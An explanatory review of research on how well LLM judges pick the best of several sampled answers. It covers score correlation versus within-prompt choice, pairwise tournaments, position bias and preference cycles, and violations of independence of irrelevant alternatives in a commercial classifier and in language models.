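Essays, chat replies and computer programs rarely match closely enough for a vote, and developers may have no reward model suited to the task. They can instead ask an LLM judge to grade each answer. Before relying on the judge, they usually check how well its scores correlate with trusted ratings across many prompts. Landesberg (2026) found in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that a judge can pass this check and still choose poorly between answers to the same prompt.

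The audit, a single-author preprint from March 2026, used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different models. Each prompt had four candidate replies, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one of them under different standing instructions) and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference ratings. Yet choosing the reply GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over a random pick. GPT-5's choice was the best of the four on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

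### What the overall correlation leaves out

Suppose an easy prompt has two replies with qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has two with qualities of 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order. The correlation over the four replies is 0.95, because the judge scores both replies to the easy prompt far higher than both replies to the hard one. But on each prompt, it gives the worse reply the higher score.

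In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference ratings and 74% in GPT-5's scores. The correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both, which leaves only the differences between replies to the same prompt.

Ties made the choices worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of replies to the same prompt. For 99% of the prompts in a subset of 500, at least two replies shared the top score, so the selector had to choose between them at random. When two scores differed, the better reply had the higher one in 67.6% of cases. Rescaling the scores would not change their order or break the ties.

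The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful reply to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain that was recovered rose to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the good replies apart.

Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
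|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Most best-of-N systems draw all their candidates from one generator, which may make the answers more alike and the choice harder. Landesberg tested this setup on 24 prompts, with four fresh draws from Llama-3.3-70B for each and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge's overall correlation with the reference ratings, which came from GPT-5.2 and not from people, was 0.70, but it recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

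### Asking which of two answers is better

A judge that gives two replies the same score may still be able to identify the better one by comparing them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of replies, using GPT-5 both to score each reply separately and to compare the two directly. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised the recovered share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs whose reference ratings differed. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with 78.5% accuracy.

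The 61.2% figure does not apply to sets of four candidates. Choosing between two replies is easier, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply, which GPT-5 almost always rejected. With four candidates, the selector also has to combine verdicts on six pairs, which may conflict, instead of relying on a single verdict.

Landesberg tested full sets of four replies on a smaller scale. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain by scoring each reply and 12.3% by comparing all six pairs. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% by scoring and 68.6% by comparing. Comparison used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is far above the 21.0% in the main audit, so the results from 40 prompts are weak evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere. In another analysis, comparisons recovered 51.3% and scores 20.7%, but only 0.02% of the prompts had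 verdicts on all six pairs. The evidence on whether comparison helps with more than two candidates is therefore mixed.

### Turning verdicts into one choice

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair, and the system chooses the candidate with the most wins. For n candidates this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A knockout pairs the candidates off, drops the losers and repeats until one remains, which takes n − 1 comparisons. A Swiss tournament keeps every candidate and pairs those with similar records in each round. A system can also compare each candidate with a few random opponents and fit scores to the results. Judges may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so careful designers have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons each method takes for 16 candidates.

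| Method | Comparisons | Judge calls with both orders | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Swiss tournament | 32 | 64 | 4 |
| Four random opponents each | 32 | 64 | 1 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 1 |

Scoring each answer separately would take 16 calls.

The knockout needs few comparisons, but one mistake can eliminate the best candidate. If only one of 16 answers is correct and the judge decides each match correctly 86% of the time, the correct answer has about a 55% chance of winning all four of its matches. In a round robin, the correct answer can lose a match and still come first, provided that the wrong answers also lose matches to each other. But if the judge ranks the wrong answers consistently, the one it ranks highest beats the other 14. If the judge also mistakenly prefers that answer to the correct one, it wins all 15 of its matches and comes first.

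A knockout can also produce different winners from the same verdicts, depending on how the answers are paired. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. If A meets D in the first round, B eliminates C and then loses to A in the final. If B or C meets D first instead, that answer wins the knockout.

| First-round matches | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, C against D | A against C | C |
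| A against C, B against D | C against B | B |
| A against D, B against C | A against B | A |

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and prefers all three to D. In a knockout tournament, whichever of A, B and C faces D in the first round wins, so the draw decides the result. A round robin gives A, B and C two wins each, so a tie-break is needed to choose between them. It takes six comparisons instead of three, but it shows that the judge has no clear favourite.

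Win counts are not directly comparable when candidates have faced different opponents, so developers often fit Bradley–Terry scores, which account for each opponent's strength. Suppose one candidate wins half of its matches against opponents with a score of 1, and another wins 60% of its matches against opponents with a score of 0. The first gets a score of 1. The second gets only about 0.4, because σ(0.4) is about 0.6, even though it won a larger share of its matches. In the cycle above, A, B and C get equal scores, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of beating either of the others, even if the judge would repeat the same three verdicts every time.

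### Position bias and cycles in real judges

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, measured how often two judges chose the answer that came first in the prompt. An unbiased judge would choose it half the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it between 43% and 49% of the time, depending on the task. GPT-5-mini chose it only 32% to 36% of the time when the answers came from GPT-5.2, but 46% to 68% of the time when they came from the much weaker Qwen3-8B, so a fixed correction for this judge would not work. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and always picks a winner, a rate of 32% means that its choice changes with the order for at least 36% of pairs.

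Guan and Du accept the judge's preference only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise pick one of the two answers at random. Showing each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments. Position then favors neither answer on average, but it still adds noise to each verdict.

The same judges were fairly consistent across triples of answers, with no cycle in 89% to 98% of them, depending on the judge and the criterion. Coin flips would leave 75% of triples without a cycle, so 89% is less impressive than it sounds. Sixteen candidates form 560 triples, so a 5% rate of cycles would mean 28 cycles.

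Cycles could be noise, because a judge that has one underlying ranking but makes random errors will form cycles among some triples by chance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation with seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly compared pairs from sets of 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers worded each question four ways, showed each pair in both orders and gave the options random labels.

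If a model's choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, and A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all combinations of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of this rule than one noisy ranking could explain. Significant violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately. In one cycle, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

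A mix of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a judge uses the ranking A, B, C for a third of its verdicts, B, C, A for another third and C, A, B for the rest. It then prefers A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, in which each verdict comes from one of several Bradley–Terry rankings or, with some probability, from a coin flip. It often predicted new verdicts better than a single ranking did.

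The number of rankings needed varied by model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for three of the tasks but about three rankings for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas. One model needed nearly five even to compare city populations, so the extra rankings need not correspond to different values. The fitting method also became less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data. The results cast doubt on the idea that more comparisons will always reveal one true order, although Chawla and colleagues did not study judges choosing among sampled answers.

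### Comparing and rewriting in OpenDeepThink

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, combine comparisons with repeated rewriting. Their system solves competitive programming problems without seeing the hidden tests, and the same model writes the programs and judges them. It works as follows:

1. Write 20 programs independently.
2. Compare each program with four others picked at random. For each pair, the judge names the program more likely to pass the tests, or declares a tie, and writes one sentence about each program's main strength or flaw.
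3. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts, with a tie as half a win for each side.
4. Keep the top five programs, discard the bottom five, and have the model rewrite each of the top 15 in light of the judge's comments. The model may also start again with a different approach. The five originals and 15 rewrites form the next set of 20.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice more.
6. Compare each of the final 20 programs with ten others, fit the scores again and submit the top program.

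Each of the three cycles takes 40 comparisons and 15 rewrites, so each problem takes 20 + 3 × 55 + 100 = 285 model calls. Calls within a step can run at the same time, and the eight sequential steps take about 27 minutes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhou and colleagues tested that model on 192 problems, which they grouped by how often its first programs passed.

| Problems | Single program | Coverage of the first 20 | Top-ranked of the first 20 | Final choice |
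|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (53) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium (75) | 76% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Hard (64) | 11% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| All (192) | 61% | 83% | 72% | 83% |

Ranking the first 20 programs accounted for most of the gain on the medium problems, but rewriting mattered more on the hard ones, where it raised the average success rate of the programs from 11% to 36%. The final ranking then raised it to 50%. The limits on ordinary best-of-N don't apply to rewriting, because a rewritten program is sampled from a new prompt that includes an earlier program and a criticism of it. It may therefore solve a problem that all of the first 20 programs failed, though this seldom happened. In runs with two weaker Gemini models, 17 problems had no correct program at the start, and the success rate never rose above 5% on any of them.

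Zhou and colleagues also convert the results on 73 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The estimated rating rose by 405 points, from 2851 for a single program to 3256 for the final choice, though the 95% interval for the final rating is wide, from 3049 to 3655. Most of the gain in problems solved came before any rewriting. A single program solved 80% of the problems, the top-ranked of the first 20 solved 92%, and the final choice solved 96%.

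Comparing two programs has only a modest advantage over judging them one at a time. On 500 pairs of one correct and one wrong program, the judge picked the correct one 86% of the time when it compared them. When it judged them separately, it got both verdicts right in 59% of pairs. But a selector can choose the correct program without both verdicts being right. In most of the remaining pairs, the judge gave the two programs the same verdict, and a random choice would be correct half the time. Counting those ties as half correct raises separate judging to about 79%, which reduces the advantage of comparison from 27 points to about seven.

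On the hard problems, judging each of the first 20 programs separately 14 times led to a correct choice 26% of the time. Ranking the same programs by pairwise comparison did so 23% of the time, but with 40 judge calls instead of 280. A stronger baseline rewrote each program six times without comparisons, then judged each final program separately eight times. On average, 33% of its final programs were correct, and selection raised accuracy to 41%, a gain of eight points. OpenDeepThink's final selection gained 14 points, from 36% to 50%. Pairwise comparison thus seems to help on these problems, but part of its advantage may come from the hundred comparisons in the last step.

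The judge's comments also improve the rewrites. In a separate test with 306 wrong programs, one round of rewriting fixed 15.7% without comments and 24.2% with comments from four comparisons. Nearly all of the benefit came from negative comments.

The method did not transfer well to every subject. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3% after two rounds of rewriting. Accuracy rose from 56% to 61% in mathematics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. That last group had only eight questions, so the drop amounts to about two questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeated selection amplifies the judge's errors where it cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

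### Separate criteria for each comparison

In each match of Guan and Du's knockout tournaments, the judge compares two answers on five specific aspects instead of asking once which is better. These aspects include domain knowledge, edge cases and mistakes in the reasoning. The answer that wins more of the five comparisons advances. With eight candidates, the tournament has seven matches and takes 70 judge calls, because the judge makes each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order.

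The table shows results for eight answers from GPT-5.2, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and the chess task requires a legal move.

| Selector | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% |
| Separate approval on each aspect | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
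| Knockout, five general comparisons per match | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Knockout, one comparison per aspect | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

General comparisons did worse than separate approval on all four tasks, so comparing answers was not enough on its own. Comparisons with specific criteria did best here and in 14 of the 15 settings that Guan and Du tested, which covered three generators and five tasks. This method can use about four times as many input tokens as separate approval, because every call includes two solutions and the judge reads each pair twice.

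Some of the advantages are small enough for the bracket draw to matter. On HMMT, the knockout scored 39.8% with the original bracket but averaged 38.1% over five random brackets, ranging from 36.6% to 40.9%. Its lead over separate approval on that task was also within the margin of error. More elaborate tournaments changed little. On the chess task, a knockout that eliminates a candidate after two losses reached 72.3%, and a Swiss tournament reached 70.3%.

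Even with good comparisons, many failures occurred because no candidate was correct. With 16 answers per problem from GPT-5.2 on HMMT, 57.0% of the problems had no correct candidate, and the tournament failed to choose a correct one on only 1.1%. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro on HLE, 34.3% of the questions had no correct candidate, and the tournament failed to choose a correct one on another 13.7%. It therefore chose correctly on about 79% of the HLE questions that had a correct candidate.

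Because the criteria are written as prompts, a user can also change what counts as better without sampling new answers. Guan and Du added a vote for conciseness to the mathematics tasks and gave it three times the weight of the others. The chosen solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, and none of the weights they tried reduced the number of correct answers by more than three on any task.

### Judges that read every candidate at once

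A selector can avoid tournaments by giving the judge all the candidates in one prompt and asking for the number of the best one. The judge makes a single choice, so there are no verdicts to combine, but its choice between two answers may still depend on which others are in the list. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for this task, which they call generative selection.

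The researchers trained their selector from Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They sampled sets of 2 to 16 answers to mathematics or programming problems and checked each answer automatically. Each set had at least one correct answer, and at most half of its answers were correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the selector for picking a correct answer. The table shows its accuracy when choosing among eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B.

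| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single draw) | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | n/a |
| 1.7B model, no selection training | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 8B model, no selection training | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Coverage | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

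Without training, the small model was barely better than choosing at random. After training, it came close to a model almost five times its size on mathematics problems, but not on programming problems. A version trained on programming problems did only slightly better on them, at 36.8%. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that errors in the unit tests made the rewards noisier than those from the mathematics checker.

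The lead over a majority vote was less than two points on both AIME tests, or about half a problem out of 30. It was 11 points on HMMT, where voting did no better than a single draw. The selector was trained only on answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it also worked on better answers. With candidates from Qwen3-8B, it reached 78.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 69.2% for a single draw and 76.7% for a majority vote. All the candidate answers must fit into one prompt, which limits how long they can be. The researchers discarded training prompts longer than 16,000 tokens.

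### When a learned comparator is enough

Judges can learn to compare answers from labelled examples, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a finite number of examples is enough. In the paper's setting, an unknown rule from a known class determines whether each answer is good or bad. The generator gives a good answer with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. For each training prompt, the learner sees k sampled answers and a label for each. It must then pick a good answer from k new samples with probability at least 1 − ε.

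Whether it can do so depends on a number that Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. Take d triples, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, and mark one answer in each triple as good. Suppose that for every one of the 2^d ways to do this, the class contains a rule under which the marked answers are good and the others are bad. Then knowing which answers are good in some triples doesn't help predict which are good in the rest. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such triples exist. The main theorem is that a class can be learned if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

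The proof that a finite dimension is enough uses a round robin. The learner trains a comparator on pairs of one good and one bad answer, compares every pair of new candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose that the candidates include at least one good answer and B bad ones, and that the comparator picks the good answer in every mixed pair. Each good answer then has at least B wins, while a bad answer can beat only the other bad ones and so has at most B − 1. The winner is therefore good, however the comparator ranks answers within each group, even if those rankings contain cycles.

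This guarantee requires a very accurate comparator. The proof uses

k ≥ (1/γ) · log(2/ε)

candidates, so that the set almost always contains a good answer, and allows errors on at most ε/(k(k − 1)) of random pairs. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, k is 37 and the comparator may be wrong on about one pair in 27,000. Guan and Du's judges were wrong in 8% to 22% of matches between a correct and an incorrect answer. A tournament can succeed with such judges, as their results show, but this theorem does not explain why. The number of training prompts it requires grows roughly with k²/ε times the alignment dimension, and each prompt needs k labels.

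Hanneke and colleagues also give cases where comparing is easier than labelling. Suppose that each prompt has its own unknown word limit and that any reply within the limit is good. A learner that doesn't know the limit cannot predict which replies to a new prompt are good, but it can still compare two replies, because the shorter one is never worse. They prove that in a case of this kind, a method cannot succeed by first learning to label answers as good or bad and then picking one labelled good. The result does not extend to reward models with numerical scores, since in the word-limit example a score that falls with length would choose correctly every time. They leave open whether numerical scores are enough in general, and also the case closest to ordinary practice, where the training data consist of two answers per prompt and a person's preference between them.

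## A decision model whose choice shifts when an option is added

If a developer adds four samples to the list an LLM judge reads, the judge may switch from one of the original answers to another, even though neither has changed. In choice theory, which models how people pick from a set of options, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules out such a switch.

### Luce's choice axiom and the second bus

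In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option i has a fixed positive strength v(i), and that someone offered the set S picks i with probability

P(i | S) = v(i) / Σ v(j), for all j in S

This is Luce's choice axiom. If we divide the probability of A by that of B, the sum cancels:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = v(A) / v(B)

S does not appear on the right side of the equation, so the odds between A and B are the same in every set that contains both. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If A has strength 6, B has strength 3, and there are no other options, their probabilities are 67% and 33%. Adding an option of strength 1 lowers them to 60% and 30%, but the odds are still two to one.

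Soft best-of-N has this form, with v = exp(r/λ), and the Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case. Both satisfy IIA as long as adding an option doesn't change the existing options' scores r. A reward model's scores meet this condition because it scores each answer separately, but a judge's scores may not if it evaluates the whole list together.

IIA has other meanings too. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that researchers have claimed both that reinforcement learning from human feedback satisfies IIA and that it does not, because they used the term for different properties. In voting theory, for example, IIA concerns how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings.

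Luce's axiom gives implausible results when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, all three options have equal strength, so the formula gives each a third, and driving falls from 50% to 33%. In practice, driving would probably stay at 50% and each bus would get 25%. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, trace this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu.

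Candidate sets often contain clones, since a model may write almost the same answer twice. Soft best-of-N picks each of two equally scored answers half the time, but if one of them appears twice, its copies together are picked 67% of the time. Clones also cause problems in the data used to train reward models, and some voting rules are designed to be unaffected by them.

Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects (1972) avoids the problem with the buses. In this theory, a person repeatedly picks a feature, favouring important ones, and discards every option that lacks it until one option is left. Picking a feature that only the car has eliminates both buses, and picking one that only the buses have eliminates the car. Colour matters only after the car has been eliminated, so the second bus takes its share entirely from the first.

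### One extra option in Jev

Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial system that does not write text. A customer sends it a passage, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option, rounded to the nearest 0.01. A bank might use Jev to sort messages by type of request and send a message to a human when the top probability is below a threshold. Such a threshold works reliably only if the probabilities don't depend on which other options are in the list.

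The researchers fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before taking any measurements, and made 299,463 calls to one version of Jev. They used 1,000 customer messages from BANKING77 (77 types of banking request), 1,000 requests from CLINC150 (150 types) and 500 news items from AG News (four topics). For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had given the highest probability in a preliminary run. The analysis of shifts covers the 647 texts for which A and B each received at least 5% probability in that run.

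They measured the odds between A and B on a logarithmic scale:

L = ln[(P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005)]

The 0.005 prevents division by zero when a probability rounds to zero. A shift of 0.1 nats changes the odds by about 10%, and a shift of 0.69 nats doubles or halves them. Each measurement is an average over calls with A before B and calls with B before A, so a preference for the first position would cancel out.

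Jev can give different probabilities for two identical calls, so some change in L would appear even if the extra option had no effect. To correct for this, the researchers measured every option set twice. Let d be the change in L when they added an option, n₂ the difference between the two measurements of the pair, and n₃ the difference between the two measurements of the set of three. For each text they calculated

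y = d² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

If the noise in each measurement of L has variance 0.01, it adds 0.02 to the expected value of d². Each repeat difference also has an expected square of 0.02, so subtracting half the sum of their squares removes that amount on average. The average of y is then the average squared real shift, and its square root is the typical (root-mean-square) shift.

The table shows this typical shift for the five kinds of added option. The change in L is averaged over the two larger datasets pooled together, with the added option last in the list. A positive value means a shift towards the correct label.

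| Added option | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | AG News | Average change in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated field | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.56 | +0.36 |

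On the two larger datasets, the shifts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for noise. Even a news topic added to a banking question shifted the odds between A and B, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. If Jev scored each option separately and then scaled the scores to add up to one, those odds would not have moved. The shifts were about as large or larger when the researchers replaced the option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the labels into the descriptions, so the names alone don't explain the shifts.

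The shifts seldom changed the final answer. Adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed Jev's top choice for 5% to 6% of BANKING77 texts, and adding a paraphrase changed it for 15%. Repeating the same call changed it for 1%. Overall accuracy stayed between 85% and 86%.

A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer, as a similarity effect would predict. But a label similar to the correct answer did not detectably lower the odds of the correct answer. When the researchers put that label first in the list, the odds moved by 0.10 nats towards the correct answer, the opposite of a similarity effect.

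### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

The paraphrase of B, the wrong answer, corresponds to the second bus. Luce's axiom predicts that adding it will not change the odds between A and B, so A will lose probability to the paraphrase. Elimination by aspects predicts that A will keep its probability and the two versions of B will split the rest. The table compares these predictions with Jev's average probabilities on 547 texts.

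| | Correct label | Original wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 65.6% | 34.4% | n/a |
| Luce's prediction | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Jev's result for the correct label is close to what elimination by aspects predicts, but the two wrong labels did not split their share equally. The log-odds of A over the original B rose by 0.365 nats, about halfway between the predictions of Luce (zero) and elimination by aspects (0.69).

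This is stronger evidence against Luce's axiom than against Tversky's theory, which would not require an equal split when the paraphrase is a worse description than the original. For a quarter of the texts, Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording. Exact duplicates would make a better test because they would be equally good descriptions.

### Longer lists and separate questions

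Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list from 2 options to 255, adding either unrelated labels or labels from the same dataset. When the dataset's labels ran out, they filled the remaining places with unrelated ones. The typical shift in the odds between A and B, compared with a list of only those two, grew almost every time the list doubled in length.

| Options in the list | Unrelated labels | Labels from the same dataset first |
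|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

A one-nat shift moves a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%, so a threshold that works for a list of ten options may be badly wrong for a list of two hundred. With 253 added labels, mostly or entirely unrelated to the text, the odds also moved against the correct answer on average, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. When labels from the same dataset were added first, accuracy with 255 labels was 83.9%.

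The model's probabilities depended on the options within a question but hardly on other questions in the same call. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.0006.

That suggests fixing the problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. When the researchers did this, the ratio between the "yes" probabilities for A and B shifted by at most about 0.02 nats, whatever other options they included. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the same list. The gap was larger with 128 options, where accuracy was 69.3% for separate questions and 84.9% for a choice from the list.

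One possible reason is that several labels can fit the same message. For "My card was refused in a shop", a model could reasonably answer "yes" to both a declined payment and a faulty card, and it has to decide which label fits better only when it chooses between them directly. Rajput and colleagues recommend choosing from the list to get one answer and asking separate questions to get scores that are comparable between lists. These scores still have to be accurate enough for their purpose.

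Two models that the researchers ran on their own computer help explain the trade-off. The first, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then scales the scores so they add up to one. For the second, a general language model called Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the researchers put all the options in one prompt and read off the probability the model gives to each option's name. The accuracy figures below cover only texts on which Jev could not easily separate A and B.

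| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option (nats) | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255, unrelated labels | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
| Accuracy with 255, same dataset first | 67.8% | 59.2% | 51.0% |

Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, nearly satisfied Luce's axiom, as its design requires. As in the example of the second bus, adding a paraphrase of the wrong label substantially reduced the correct label's share. Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options, so separate scoring need not reduce accuracy on short lists, but its accuracy fell more as the list grew. Qwen read the options together, as Jev appears to do, yet was less stable and less accurate. Because the three models differ in other ways, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reading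 options together.

### Supplied labels and sampled answers

The study covers one version of one product on one kind of task, and the researchers supplied short labels as the options. Sampled answers to a prompt are longer, often share whole passages, and all address the same question. The results for labels from the same dataset are therefore closer to this case, but even they may not predict how a judge would choose among sixteen essays or programs.

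The preprint also comes from a small company, AltSlate Labs. The "independent reviewer" that recalculated the main results was Claude, Anthropic's language model, which had also helped with the design, analysis and writing, so the check was less independent than its description suggests. In another check, Claude found that 4 of 300 similar labels were plausible correct answers, which could slightly inflate those shifts. The pre-registration and raw responses are available only on request. Random error is unlikely to explain the main results because the number of calls was large, but there could still be a mistake in the materials or the analysis.

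A test of portfolio choices by Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, suggests that the problem is not specific to Jev. They asked twelve language models to choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and its risk, and then added a third that was worse than both in both respects. They scored each comparison with the index

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

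where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two. An index of 1 means no change. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single comparison, those values would mean shifts of about 2.7 and 0.16 nats.

The ranking of the models is hard to interpret because the index also depends on how strongly a model responds to differences between investments. If a small difference in return changes a model's odds a lot, a small disturbance will too. Gemma 4 had the strongest response and the lowest index, while Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest response and the highest index. Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest of their six tests, but eleven of the twelve models scored lower on a test with two identical investments, where the labels A and B should have been equally likely. The models had to answer with a single token, so the results don't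 show what they would choose after reasoning.

Removing an option can also change the relative probabilities of the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports this for survey questions and illustrates it with a question about how important family is. Removing the answer "not at all important" might lower the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise that of "not very important" from 7% to 15%, even though the removed answer had very little probability.

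### Attraction and compromise

Psychologists have found that adding some options changes people's choices in predictable directions. Suppose printer A is cheap and basic, while B costs more and prints better. A third printer that costs slightly more than B and prints slightly worse, but still better than A, is inferior to B but not to A. Adding it may lead people to choose B more often, which is called the attraction effect. If the third printer is instead much better and much more expensive than B, B becomes the middle option, and any resulting increase in its appeal is called the compromise effect.

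Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, describe these effects by letting an option's score depend on the set:

u(j, S) = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

Here v(j) is the score of option j on its own, v(j; k) is the change when k is present, and v(j; k, l) is the further change when k and l are both present. The choice probabilities are proportional to exp(u). If every term after the first is zero, the formula reduces to Luce's axiom. Attraction is a positive v(j; k) when k is clearly worse than j, similarity is a negative v(j; k) when the two are alike, and compromise is a positive v(j; k, l) when j lies between k and l.

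Suppose A and B start with equal scores and a decoy adds 0.5 to B's score. If the decoy receives 2% of the choices, B's share rises from 50% to 61%. Luce's axiom does not allow this, because it requires any added option to lower the probability of all the others.

Tests of language models have given conflicting results on whether these effects occur. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job applicants, and a compromise effect that was clearer in GPT-4. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, also found attraction, compromise and similarity effects in several GPT models, though the pattern differed somewhat from the one seen in people.

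Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a different result. They gave GPT-4.1 the survey answers of 501 people, one person at a time, and asked it to choose between printers, televisions or phone plans as that person would. The people, given the same choices, showed an attraction effect, but GPT-4.1 did not. The people showed no overall compromise effect, while GPT-4.1 chose the middle option less often from three options than from two.

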